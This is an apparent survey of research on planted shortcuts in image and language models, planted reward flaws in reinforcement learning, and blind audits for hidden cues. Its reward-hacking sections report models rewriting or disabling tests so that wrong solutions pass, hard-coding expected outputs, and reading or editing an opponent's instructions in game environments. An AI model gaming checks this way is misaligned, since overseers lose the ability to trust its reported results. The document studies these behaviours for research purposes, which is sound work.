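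A ResNet-50, a common image network, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, scored 58.7% on the hard many-to-many test with ordinary training and 68.9% with the best of five mitigations. All methods scored 98% to 99% on new images that kept the training backgrounds. The errors suggest that the changed backgrounds caused the lower scores. For example, networks often mistook a bulldog on a mountain for a dachshund.

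Lynch and colleagues set the "easy", "medium" and "hard" levels by trying out combinations of breeds and backgrounds and seeing how well ordinary training did. They offer no theory of why one combination is harder than another, and the order doesn't hold for both of their main networks. In the many-to-many version, the smaller ResNet-18 did worse on hard than on medium (47.0% against 51.4%), while the ResNet-50 did better on hard (58.7% against 53.1%).

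Newer image models have since passed 70%. *A²* (2026) combined DINOv2, a family of networks pretrained on images without labels, with a method that classifies crops of the picture. It scored 89.7% on the hard one-to-one test and 87.1% on the hard many-to-many test. Without cropping, a small DINOv2 network scored 80.5% and 66.6%, so the better network alone did not beat the best result from 2023 on the many-to-many test. Cropping helps by removing the background, so it would not help with a misleading cue on the dog itself, such as a collar.

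### Cues of equal predictivity

None of these benchmarks shows which cue a network uses when the data don't favour one over another. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which several cues each predicted the label perfectly. For instance, every image in the first class might show a small red square and every image in the second a medium-sized green ellipse, so a network could tell the classes apart by colour, size or shape alone.

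The test images contain every combination of the cues, and the researchers scored each network on them once per cue, treating that cue as the label. Suppose there are three classes and a network follows only colour. It scores 100% when colour is the label. When shape is the label, it is right only on images where shape and colour belong to the same class, which is one image in three. A network that follows one cue completely therefore scores 33.3% on each of the others.

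On pictures of simple shapes, a plain feed-forward network, a vision transformer and a ResNet-20 all scored close to 100% for colour. The first two scored 33.3% for the other cues, while the ResNet-20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. On photographs of faces, all three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. This order changed little over ten runs with different starting weights.

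When Scimeca and colleagues left out the leading cue, the models relied on another instead, which was scale for the shapes and gender for the faces. A mitigation that removes one known cue may therefore only shift the model to the next one, and a benchmark with a single planted cue would not reveal this.

On the face images, no single cue explained the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those in training. The researchers take this as a sign of a further cue that nobody had labelled. That is possible, but a network that combined ethnicity, gender and age by vote would produce a similar pattern.

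Their explanation for the preferences agrees with simplicity bias. Far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. They estimated how briefly each cue can be described, and the resulting ranking matched the order in which networks preferred the cues.

The face experiment is closer to natural data than the shape experiment because the researchers selected real photographs and did not draw anything on them. But age, gender and ethnicity were perfectly correlated in those photographs, whereas the correlations in an ordinary photo collection are weaker and uneven. The order of preference among these cues may be the same for models trained on ordinary photos, but the degree of reliance on them probably differs.

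### Contests between features of text

In a later experiment, researchers ran similar contests on text, with 37 features instead of three or four. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, by training it further on a new task. In one contest, the first class consisted of computer code with Spanish text and the second of ordinary English prose. The model could separate the classes by learning to tell code from prose or Spanish from English. When the researchers tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language.

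The researchers ran 1,326 such contests, covering 663 pairs of features with the correlation in both directions. Another language model wrote the passages, and a third checked that each passage had the intended features. They measured the result of each contest as the model's log-odds for one class over the other, averaged over the two kinds of test passage. A margin of 8 means odds of about 3,000 to 1.

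One number per feature turned out to predict most of the results. If s_A and s_B are the strengths of features A and B, then the margin by which A wins is roughly

margin(A over B) ≈ s_A − s_B.

The strengths work like chess ratings. When fitted to all pairs but one, they correctly predicted the winner of the remaining pair 92.4% of the time. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of triplets.

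The language of a passage and leetspeak, in which digits replace some letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. Exaggerating the weaker feature, for example by making every sentence a wild falsehood, moved the margin by 3.7 on average, whereas clear wins had margins of 10 to 30. If the lies in a lie classifier's training data also differ from the truths in tone or format, the classifier will probably learn the tone or format.

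Many fixed marks, such as a random string inserted once or a set opening sentence, influenced fine-tuning far more than their effect on the model's internal activations would suggest. Experimenters often plant random strings as cues. If a model picks up such strings unusually readily in fine-tuning, experiments that use them will overstate how readily it picks up subtler cues.

The single scale has exceptions. For some pairs of features, the winner changed when the researchers reversed the correlation. In close contests, about 40% of the fine-tuned models gave the same answer to nearly every passage and so used neither feature. The researchers did not check all the code in detail. They thought at least one of their conclusions was more likely than not to be wrong, but they put the chance that the overall picture is right at about 80%.

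### Planted tokens and phrasing

Most planted-cue experiments on text insert a cue that correlates with one label. Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, did this during low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. They inserted a single token, such as a date, into a growing share of the training texts and measured how much accuracy the model lost.

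The project page for *LoRA Users Beware* shows the effect at the highest rate. The base model assigned 14,003 of 25,000 texts to one class and 10,997 to the other. After fine-tuning with a date tied to the first class, the split was 24,686 to 314. With a date tied to the second class, it was 512 to 24,488, so the text itself had almost no effect on the assigned class in either case.

The effect of the rank, which is the size of the matrices LoRA adds, depends on how heavily the experimenters insert the token. Low-rank models were more vulnerable under heavy insertion, but under light insertion a higher rank made the model rely more on the token. Testing one rank with one amount of insertion therefore can't show whether LoRA makes shortcuts worse.

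Some researchers have planted subtler cues than a date pasted into a review. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) distinguishes cues of occurrence, style and concept, and uses a setting between 0 and 1 to control how strongly each correlates with the label. An occurrence cue is a particular word or phrase. A style cue is a way of writing, so texts of one class might sound like Shakespeare. The concept cues use beer reviews in which the label concerns one quality, such as how the beer feels in the mouth, and the cue is a remark about another, such as its smell. Reviewers who like one quality of a beer often like the others too, so this cue resembles a natural one more than a random string does.

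Researchers can also plant cues in the example answers and preference data used to train language models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) planted cues at rates of 10% and 90% while training three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. On one instruction-following task, models trained on preferred and rejected answers averaged 40.1% accuracy at the low rate and 37.1% at the high rate, and all three lost some accuracy. On another, models trained on example answers alone scored zero at both rates, so those scores can't show whether the cue had an effect.

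### Varying the dose

The strongest evidence from planted cues comes from experiments that vary only the amount of the cue. At the low end, *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) added a small pattern to between 0 and 5,000 images of one class, in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. The smallest amounts were a few images. Networks learned to associate the pattern with the class even when it was rare. An auditor checking a random sample of the training data would almost certainly miss such a rare cue.

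In the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) varied the complexity of the cue instead of its frequency. Each image showed a handwritten digit as a black silhouette on a small photograph, and each of the ten digits had its own set of backgrounds. The background always predicted the label in training, but with more backgrounds per digit, the network had more to memorise. In the test, each digit appeared on backgrounds from another digit's set.

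A small network scored 37.5% in the test with four backgrounds per digit, 71.3% with eight, and above 91% with 32 or more, close to the 94% of a network that saw only digits. Hidayat also counted how often a network gave the answer that belonged to the background. This happened nearly every time with the fewest backgrounds and in 26.9% of cases with eight. The count is useful because accuracy can also fall for other reasons, such as a background that is new to the network.

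The point at which the network stopped relying on the shortcut also depended on the loss function and the network's size, which are unrelated to the cue. Hidayat trained with mean squared error, one way of scoring a network's mistakes. With cross-entropy, the more usual choice for classifiers, accuracy at eight backgrounds was 33 percentage points lower. Two larger networks scored 13.0% and 26.6% at eight backgrounds, perhaps because they could memorise more of them. Hidayat cautions that the larger networks sometimes failed to train properly and that the comparison excludes those runs.

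The number of counterexamples also mattered in the experiment with 37 text features, but their share of the data did not. The researchers added passages that broke the link between two features and labeled them according to the weaker one. When they added all the passages of one of the two missing combinations, such as English code, the model handled the other correctly in 69% of pairs. It usually failed when the shortcut was much stronger than the intended feature, and most of those failures involved features such as lying.

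These experiments establish cause, which observation rarely can. The experimenter sets the amount of the planted cue, so nothing else in the data explains why accuracy falls as that amount rises. Plotting accuracy against the amount of the cue also shows where a model switches from one rule to another, which cannot be seen from a single benchmark score.

However, no such curve can show how often cues of a given strength occur in real data, because the experimenter set that frequency. Nor does it show that the chosen cue is typical, since designers often keep the cues that work. Lynch and colleagues picked their difficulty levels by how well ordinary training did, and Plumb and colleagues dropped the object pairs that caused little harm. *Peel, Don't Whack* added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second cue. The first, faint version had little effect on its own, although it lowered accuracy by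 about 9 points when the background was misleading too. Designers would seldom include a cue with so little effect on its own in a benchmark, but natural data may contain many such cues.

### What the model knew beforehand

Experimenters control the training set, but most start from a model that someone else has already trained on other data. This pretraining can make a planted cue easier or harder to learn than they intended, in which case the cue's reported strength differs from its effective strength for that model.

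*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) tested this by controlling both pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers generated pretraining data, varying how common a certain token was, and then fine-tuned the model on a task about that token with a planted cue. If the token had been rare in pretraining, the model learned the new task only when the cue was imperfect and the learning rate (the size of each update) was high enough. The same planted cue could therefore block learning in one model but not in another, depending on their pretraining data.

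With a low learning rate, fine-tuning changed the model surprisingly little. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored performance on the original task and damaged it on the new one. The researchers conclude that the model had kept its old abilities and added a small mechanism on top that used the cue. A network trained from scratch has no old abilities to keep, so it can't rely on a cue in this way.

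The evidence from image benchmarks is less controlled, but the differences are large. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-50 scored 60.0% on its worst group, while the small, simple network in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) scored 7% to 9%. Those networks also differ in size and design. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) kept more of the procedure fixed by taking four pretrained networks and refitting only the last layer of each on Waterbirds and CelebA. Worst-group accuracy after ordinary training ranged from 20% to 84% across these settings. Part of that range comes from the two datasets, but the harm varies too much for a planted cue to have a fixed strength independent of the model.

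Larger pretrained models aren't always more robust to planted shortcuts. On the hard many-to-many version of Spawrious, *A²* reports 68.4% for a DINOv2 network with 21 million parameters and 61.4% for one with 1.1 billion, both on crops from the centre of the image.

Pretraining can even supply the cue. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested a version of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, on Waterbirds without training it on the benchmark. Its accuracy was 75.3% on average and 47.2% on the worst group, a gap that the planted correlation can't explain because CLIP wasn't trained on it. CLIP may have learned to associate gulls with the sea from ordinary photographs, or the birds in its worst group may be harder to recognise. If it did learn that association, Waterbirds measures a mixture of a planted and a natural cue in any model with similar pretraining.

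Researchers could correct for pretraining if they could measure a cue's availability before fine-tuning. One way is to measure how easily the cue can be extracted from the pretrained model, since a feature's extractability is linked to its influence after fine-tuning. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* measured extractability with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations.

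In the experiment with 37 text features, though, the ranking by probes only partly matched the ranking by fine-tuning. The correlation between the two was 0.87 for an earlier list of 21 features and fell to 0.63 when the researchers extended the list. The disagreement came mainly from the added features, which were the safety-related ones and the planted marks.

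## Training experiments with planted flaws in rewards

Experimenters plant a flaw in a reward by adding a bonus for something irrelevant or leaving a loophole, then check whether the policy starts to exploit it. Because the policy produces its own training examples, it has to show the behaviour by chance before the reward can strengthen that behaviour.

These experiments usually train the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). At each step the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program or a judge scores them. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If no answer in the group shows a behaviour, a bonus for it has no effect on the update.

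### Bonuses for irrelevant features

When no program can check an answer, developers often let a language model judge it against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. These judges have biases of their own, and in a normal training run it is hard to tell real improvement from an exploited bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by using two judges. One scored each answer against the rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other checked only whether the answer had a chosen irrelevant feature. The reward was

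reward = rubric score + α · b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The size of the bonus, α, was 0.5 in the main experiments, or half the range of the rubric score.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions. On each dataset they tried four bonuses, one per run, which rewarded particular words, a polite or reassuring tone at the end, praise for the model's own answer, and a fixed three-part format.

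Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. The researchers dated its start to the step by which two measures had risen: the gap between the reward and the rubric score, and the share of top-scoring answers that had the feature. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. This is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, so a value below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

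| Bonus for | VerInstruct: first step of hacking | VerInstruct: odds ratio | HealthBench: first step of hacking | HealthBench: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 460 | 0.57 |
| Format | 301 | 0.86 | No hacking | – |
| Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 91 | 0.91 |
| Tone | No hacking | – | 68 | 1.02 |

Within each dataset, hacking started later when the odds ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it appears in, so the feature is already becoming common before the policy exploits the bonus. The pattern is based on six runs of one model, and it holds less well across the two datasets, where the feature with the highest ratio was only the third to be exploited.

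The choice of feature affected when hacking began more than the size of the bonus (α) did. Raising α from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start of hacking from step 133 to step 70 for particular words on HealthBench, and from step 316 to step 262 for format on VerInstruct. With α fixed at 0.5, hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478.

Once hacking had started, the share of answers with the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. Format was the exception and rose slowly at every bonus size. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to use the format, it complied in only 66% of trials, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. A policy can therefore discover a flaw but exploit it slowly because the behaviour is difficult.

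The hacking hurt the model's performance on HealthBench. The model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but only 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Both these scores and the rubric scores come from a language model applying criteria, and such a judge may have biases that nobody planted. To check the rubric judge, two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

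No hacking appeared for tone on VerInstruct or for format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think that both behaviours are too rare on those tasks for the policy to find them in a run of normal length. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the tone result well. The tone bonus produced the fastest hacking on HealthBench, where medical advice naturally ends with reassurance. The model produced the tone in nearly 99% of trials when asked, so inability can't explain the difference. The format result is harder to interpret because the model struggled with the format even when asked, so the behaviour may have been too difficult as well as too rare.

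### A correct reward that teaches the wrong rule

A reward can score every answer correctly and still allow a shortcut. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the biased version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A. A control version had the same questions with the options shuffled. The test used 135 new questions, also with shuffled options.

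The shortcut was easy to discover, because a model that guesses already picks A about a quarter of the time. After training on shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% on the test and chose A on 33% of the questions. After biased training, it scored about 26% and chose A on 99%, almost exactly what always answering A would produce. Llama 3.1-8B scored 31% after biased training, compared with 82% after training on shuffled options.

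The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly ignored the shortcut and kept their high accuracy. Ability alone doesn't explain this, since Llama 3.1-8B was also good at the problems. The training schedule may have strengthened the shortcut in the other models. In the first stage, the models answered with only a letter and could not write out any working, so choosing A was probably much easier than solving the problem.

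Many models that had learned to choose A could still do the maths. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one drink cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then answered A. A language-model judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of that model's test answers. A stricter check that compared only the final number in the reasoning found it in 19%. The shortcut seems to have been added on top of an ability that the model kept, as in the earlier fine-tuning study where removing a few neurons restored performance on the original task.

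The preference for A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after biased training, compared with 27% after shuffled training. Mishra and colleagues also tested a question about choosing a career, with one violent option and one honest one, and swapped the order of the options. The same model chose the violent option in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B, so the model was following position rather than content.

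The researchers trained the biased models for 200 more steps on shuffled options to see whether they would unlearn the shortcut. The mismatch between reasoning and choice almost disappeared in Qwen2.5-3B, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B it fell only from 43% to 25%, with large differences between runs. The shortcut lasted longer outside maths, and two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. That test had only 50 questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a developer who checked only the maths scores could wrongly conclude that a model had recovered.

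Position predicted the reward perfectly in this experiment, so the training data had no counterexamples. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme case. A natural bias in answer positions would normally be weaker, and the theory of counterexamples suggests that models would rely on it less.

### A test that the policy can rewrite

Some planted loopholes let a policy tamper with the check on its work. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the policy must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, returns both, and earns the reward if the returned test passes. A separate program, whose result is not used in training, checks the solution against the original problem. An answer counts as hacking if it passes the returned test but does not solve the original problem, so the researchers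 can measure the hacking rate exactly without a judge.

Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to exploit the loophole. The other six improved at the arithmetic instead, although the loophole was available throughout.

The researchers then added a common step before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning models on 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. They had kept every solution that passed its test, as developers often do. About 1.2% of these solutions (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating, although nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat.

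Right after fine-tuning, the models still hacked very rarely, but during reinforcement learning the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to 80–90%. Neither had hacked without the fine-tuning. Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero even with the fine-tuning, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the model eventually solved about 78% of the problems. The loophole and the reward were the same with and without the cheating solutions, so the difference came from those few examples. The examples also seem to have influenced how the models cheated. After fine-tuning on them, Qwen2.5-7B disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without them, changed the problem into one it could solve.

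The researchers also varied the share of cheating solutions in the fine-tuning set while keeping its size at 2,000 solutions. With 5% cheating solutions, Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19%. With 10% or 20%, it reached roughly 50%. Llama 3.2-3B's rate reached about 80% in all three cases, and a larger share of cheating solutions only made it rise faster.

Countdown-Code combines a planted loophole with examples of cheating that arose naturally. Khalifa and colleagues criticise testbeds with artificially constructed vulnerabilities but defend their own, arguing that coding agents in real training have also had write access to their tests. They accept that their loophole covers only open cheating within a single answer, not hacks that a model hides or spreads over many steps.

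The habit carried over to HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A language-model monitor looked for solutions that passed the visible tests by exploiting them, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 3% before any training to 38% after training on Countdown-Code. Unlike in training, the models exploited the visible tests by writing the expected results into their solutions.

### Loopholes for finished models

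Researchers can also use planted loopholes to test models that have finished training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) placed text-based games such as Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship inside a simulated file system. They planted four kinds of flaw: a file containing the solution, an error in the game's code, a file revealing the opponent's instructions, and a file that let a player insert text into the opponent's instructions. The surrounding program automatically records every use of a flaw.

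The researchers ran 12 models through three-game series and counted a series as hacked if the model used a flaw in any game. On average, the models exploited the code error in 34.8% of series, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5%, opened the solution file in 12.7% and edited the opponent's instructions in 3.8%. Averaged over the four flaws, the models' rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

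How often a model exploited one loophole was a poor guide to how often it exploited another. GPT-5.4-mini never opened a solution file but exploited the code error in 40% of series. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of series and edited them in under 6%. If one model's rates can differ this much between two planted loopholes in the same games, neither rate is likely to predict how often it would exploit a natural one.

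The models hacked more when the games were harder and when the flaw was easier to find. In one Wordle experiment, the researchers hid the solution file at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location, and Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file in every run. At the next level, the file was in the model's starting folder, but the prompt no longer mentioned it. Neither model opened it at that level or any harder one. A rate of 0% can therefore mean that the model never looked for the file, not that it would have refused to open it.

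The program may also flag models that were only exploring, because it raises a flag as soon as a model reads the solution file, and the standard prompts did not forbid opening other files. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that some models described the flaw as a cheat before using it, and that a model that had hacked one game almost always hacked later ones. Explicitly telling the models not to hack lowered the rates, but not to zero.

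### The discovery problem

A simple calculation shows why rare behaviours are slow to take hold. Suppose a policy shows some behaviour in a fraction p of its answers and earns a bonus b each time. Write p as 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a number that training can adjust. The average bonus is b·p, and the basic method of following the gradient changes θ at a rate proportional to

b · p · (1 − p).

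While p is small, this rate is almost proportional to p. If the behaviour appears in 1% of answers, the push towards it is about 100 times as strong as if it appeared in 0.01%. The rarer behaviour also takes roughly 90 times as long to spread to half of all answers. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which changes the exact times, but a behaviour the model has never sampled still gets no push.

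In classification, how strongly early training pushes a model towards a cue depends on how well the cue predicts the label. When a policy is trained on rewards, how often it already exploits the flaw matters as much as how reliably doing so earns the reward. That starting frequency depends on pretraining, earlier fine-tuning and the wording of the prompt, so the same planted flaw can be easy for one model to discover and almost impossible for another.

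Models can also try an exploit before they are able to make it work. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) trained two small models on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the tests. The models did so in many of their answers from the first step, but most of these attempts failed because the rewritten tests still contained checks that the models' own solutions couldn't pass. After about 10 steps the models mostly went back to solving the problems. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, this time so that any solution passed, and hacking soon dominated. The sequence was the same in five repetitions with each model.

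Whether the models returned to hacking depended on how much reward they could earn from correct solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept producing correct solutions and never returned to hacking, but the weaker Llama 3.2-3B did return to it. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. A planted loophole may therefore look harmless on easy tasks and cause severe hacking on hard ones.

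A policy can also fail to discover the intended behaviour. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted a set of small grid games from 2017 for language models. In some of these games, the observed reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. When they trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward, that reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, because the models could already collect some reward and settled on that strategy before finding a safe one.

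Even when the gap between two rewards is known, an agent's behavior and scores can be misread. In one game the agent should complete laps of a track, but GPT-5-mini sometimes got stuck moving back and forth between two squares. This looks more like poor exploration than a successful exploit, though Çağatan and Zhao call it reward hacking, because the loop earned less than playing properly. GPT-5-mini's average observed reward was 9.4, while a version of Qwen3 that completed laps averaged 24.1. In another game, which tests whether agents resist being switched off, the same Qwen3 model got a good hidden score because it mistook the switch-off square for an item to collect.

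### Tuning testbeds until hacking appears

Policies fail to discover many planted flaws, so researchers often adjust a testbed until the policy exploits it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) say they did this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, where they built six toy tasks for a very small language model to test a method of removing hacks. One task gave a small bonus for emphatic words such as "actually" in answers to questions about colour. The researchers tuned the conditions so that ordinary training led to frequent hacking, and so that penalising the hacks their monitor could detect did not remove the ones it could not detect.

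The planted behaviours already occurred in 0.3% to 14.7% of answers before training, so training did not have to create them from scratch. Ward and colleagues also used Countdown-Code with a larger model, which they first fine-tuned on the solutions that included cheating so that it would discover hacks more consistently. They state that they did not measure how often such conditions arise in practice.

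Wu and Tang also acknowledge that their set-up is meant to make hacking observable, not to represent production systems, where developers could simply stop the model from changing the tests. Mishra and colleagues say they deliberately made their shortcut available.

The usual defence of planted flaws is that a testbed needs a visible effect. Researchers can't tell whether a mitigation reduces hacking if the model doesn't hack without it, and they can't test a method for dating the start of hacking without runs in which hacking starts. Drug trials likewise enrol people who have the disease, and nobody reads the enrolment figures as an estimate of how common it is. The defence is sound as long as researchers claim only that a mitigation helps by a given amount if a policy hacks in the way tested.

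It doesn't justify treating the hacking rate in a tuned testbed as an estimate of risk, or leaving out runs without hacking when testing a detector. Wang and colleagues evaluated their detector on the six runs with hacking but not on the two without, so their results show how accurately it dates hacking but not how often it raises a false alarm. They did report the two runs without hacking, and Khalifa and colleagues reported the six models that didn't exploit the loophole. Without these results, it would be much harder to see how important discovery is.

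Tuning also favours flaws that a small model finds quickly. Khalifa and colleagues trained for five passes over 4,000 problems, or 20,000 prompts. If the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a behaviour that occurs once in a million answers would have about a 27% chance of appearing at least once. In a run 100 times as long, it would appear about 32 times, and the reward could strengthen it each time. Long training runs can therefore uncover natural flaws that a testbed of this size would usually miss, even if the experimenters had planted the same flaw.

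## Blind tests: can a hidden planted cue be found?

A training experiment shows whether a model uses a cue that the experimenter already suspects, but people who audit a deployed model often have no particular cue in mind. In a blind test, researchers imitate this situation by planting a cue that a person or program has to find without being told about it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can measure recall, the share of planted cues that the search finds.

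An auditor who already knows the cue only has to add it and count how many answers change. An auditor who doesn't suspect the hospital tag has to choose an X-ray that happens to have it, ask about the class linked to the tag, and then recognise the tag as a problem. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study to measure how much difference knowing the cue beforehand makes.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

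Besides the hospital tag, Adebayo and colleagues planted vertical stripes and a blurred background. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each altered training set, one cue marked one class.

The test only makes sense if the network relies on the planted cue, so the researchers defined a spurious score. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the cue's class, and then added the cue. If j is the class that the cue marks, then

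spurious score = P(answer with cue = j | answer without cue ≠ j).

They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. The study therefore compares networks that rely almost completely on a cue with networks that rely on almost none of them. A natural cue that changed a third of a network's answers would fall between the two thresholds, where the study has no results.

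The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. Heat maps mark the pixels that most affect an answer. Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept, which the user defines by supplying example images. Training-image rankings list the training images that most influenced an answer. Three measures of reliability compare the explanations under different conditions:

- **Known spurious signal detection (K-SSD)** compares the spurious network's explanations of images with the cue to an ideal explanation that marks only the cue. A high score means that the method points to the cue.
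- **The cause-for-concern measure (CCM)** compares the spurious and normal networks on images without the cue. A high score means that an auditor who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
- **The false alarm measure (FAM)** compares the two networks on images with the cue. A high score means that the normal network appears to rely on the cue too.

For heat maps, all three use a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the hand X-ray results for two of the four heat-map methods. The input gradient measures how much the output responds to each pixel, and guided backpropagation is a variant that keeps only positive contributions.

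| Measure | Tag: input gradient | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: input gradient | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CCM | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| FAM | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Both methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but neither highlighted the blur. Guided backpropagation marked the tag better, but on untagged images its maps looked much the same for both networks. The input gradient's maps differed more between the networks, but that would be little help to an auditor, who normally has one network and no sound copy to compare it with.

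Heat maps also highlighted the tag when the network did not rely on it. On tagged dog photographs, the normal network's input-gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map that marks only the tag, compared with 0.71 for the network that did rely on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it.

Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but did not reveal the blur. When the researchers supplied only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. An automatic version uses image segments as concepts, so the user doesn't have to think of any. The segmentation worked for the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Training-image rankings had the same weakness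 as heat maps, because the auditor had to start from an image that contained the cue.

The researchers then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, with or without the help of explanations. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One randomly chosen group received a warning about possible spurious signals and the other did not. These were the median ratings:

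| Explanation shown | No warning: normal model | No warning: spurious model | Warning: normal model | Warning: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nobody clearly rejected the spurious model without a warning, and that after a warning, only people who saw concept scores clearly rejected it. But the warning also lowered that group's rating of the normal model, so the gap between the two models was one point with or without the warning. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether the warning made people better at telling the models apart or just more sceptical. Without a warning, explanations lowered the spurious model's rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale and probably wouldn't stop anyone from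 deploying the model.

### Evidence that people can't see

People may overlook evidence of a planted cue in an explanation. To test for such evidence, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 image networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to distinguish the two kinds of network, using explanations from 70 of each. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks, where 0.5 is chance.

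The idea comes from information theory. With a perfect classifier, the average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

They used two collections of computer-generated shapes. The cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. Heat maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one collection and between 0.99 and 1.00 on the other. On the second collection, the score was at least 0.98 even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it. People could see no obvious sign of the cue in those heat maps.

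Cardozo and colleagues also showed that the earlier measures are hard to interpret. In a toy task, K-SSD scored heat maps of pure noise at 0.965, close to its maximum, while their own measure scored the same maps at 0.512.

Their classifier had a large advantage over a human auditor, though, because it had learned from 70 networks that relied on the cue it was looking for, even if nobody had described that cue to it. The two studies are therefore compatible. The explanations contain the evidence, but extracting it took a labelled collection of defective networks, which nobody has for an undiscovered natural cue. A test closer to a real audit would train the classifier on networks that rely on squares and stripes, then test it on networks that rely on noise.

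### Planted words

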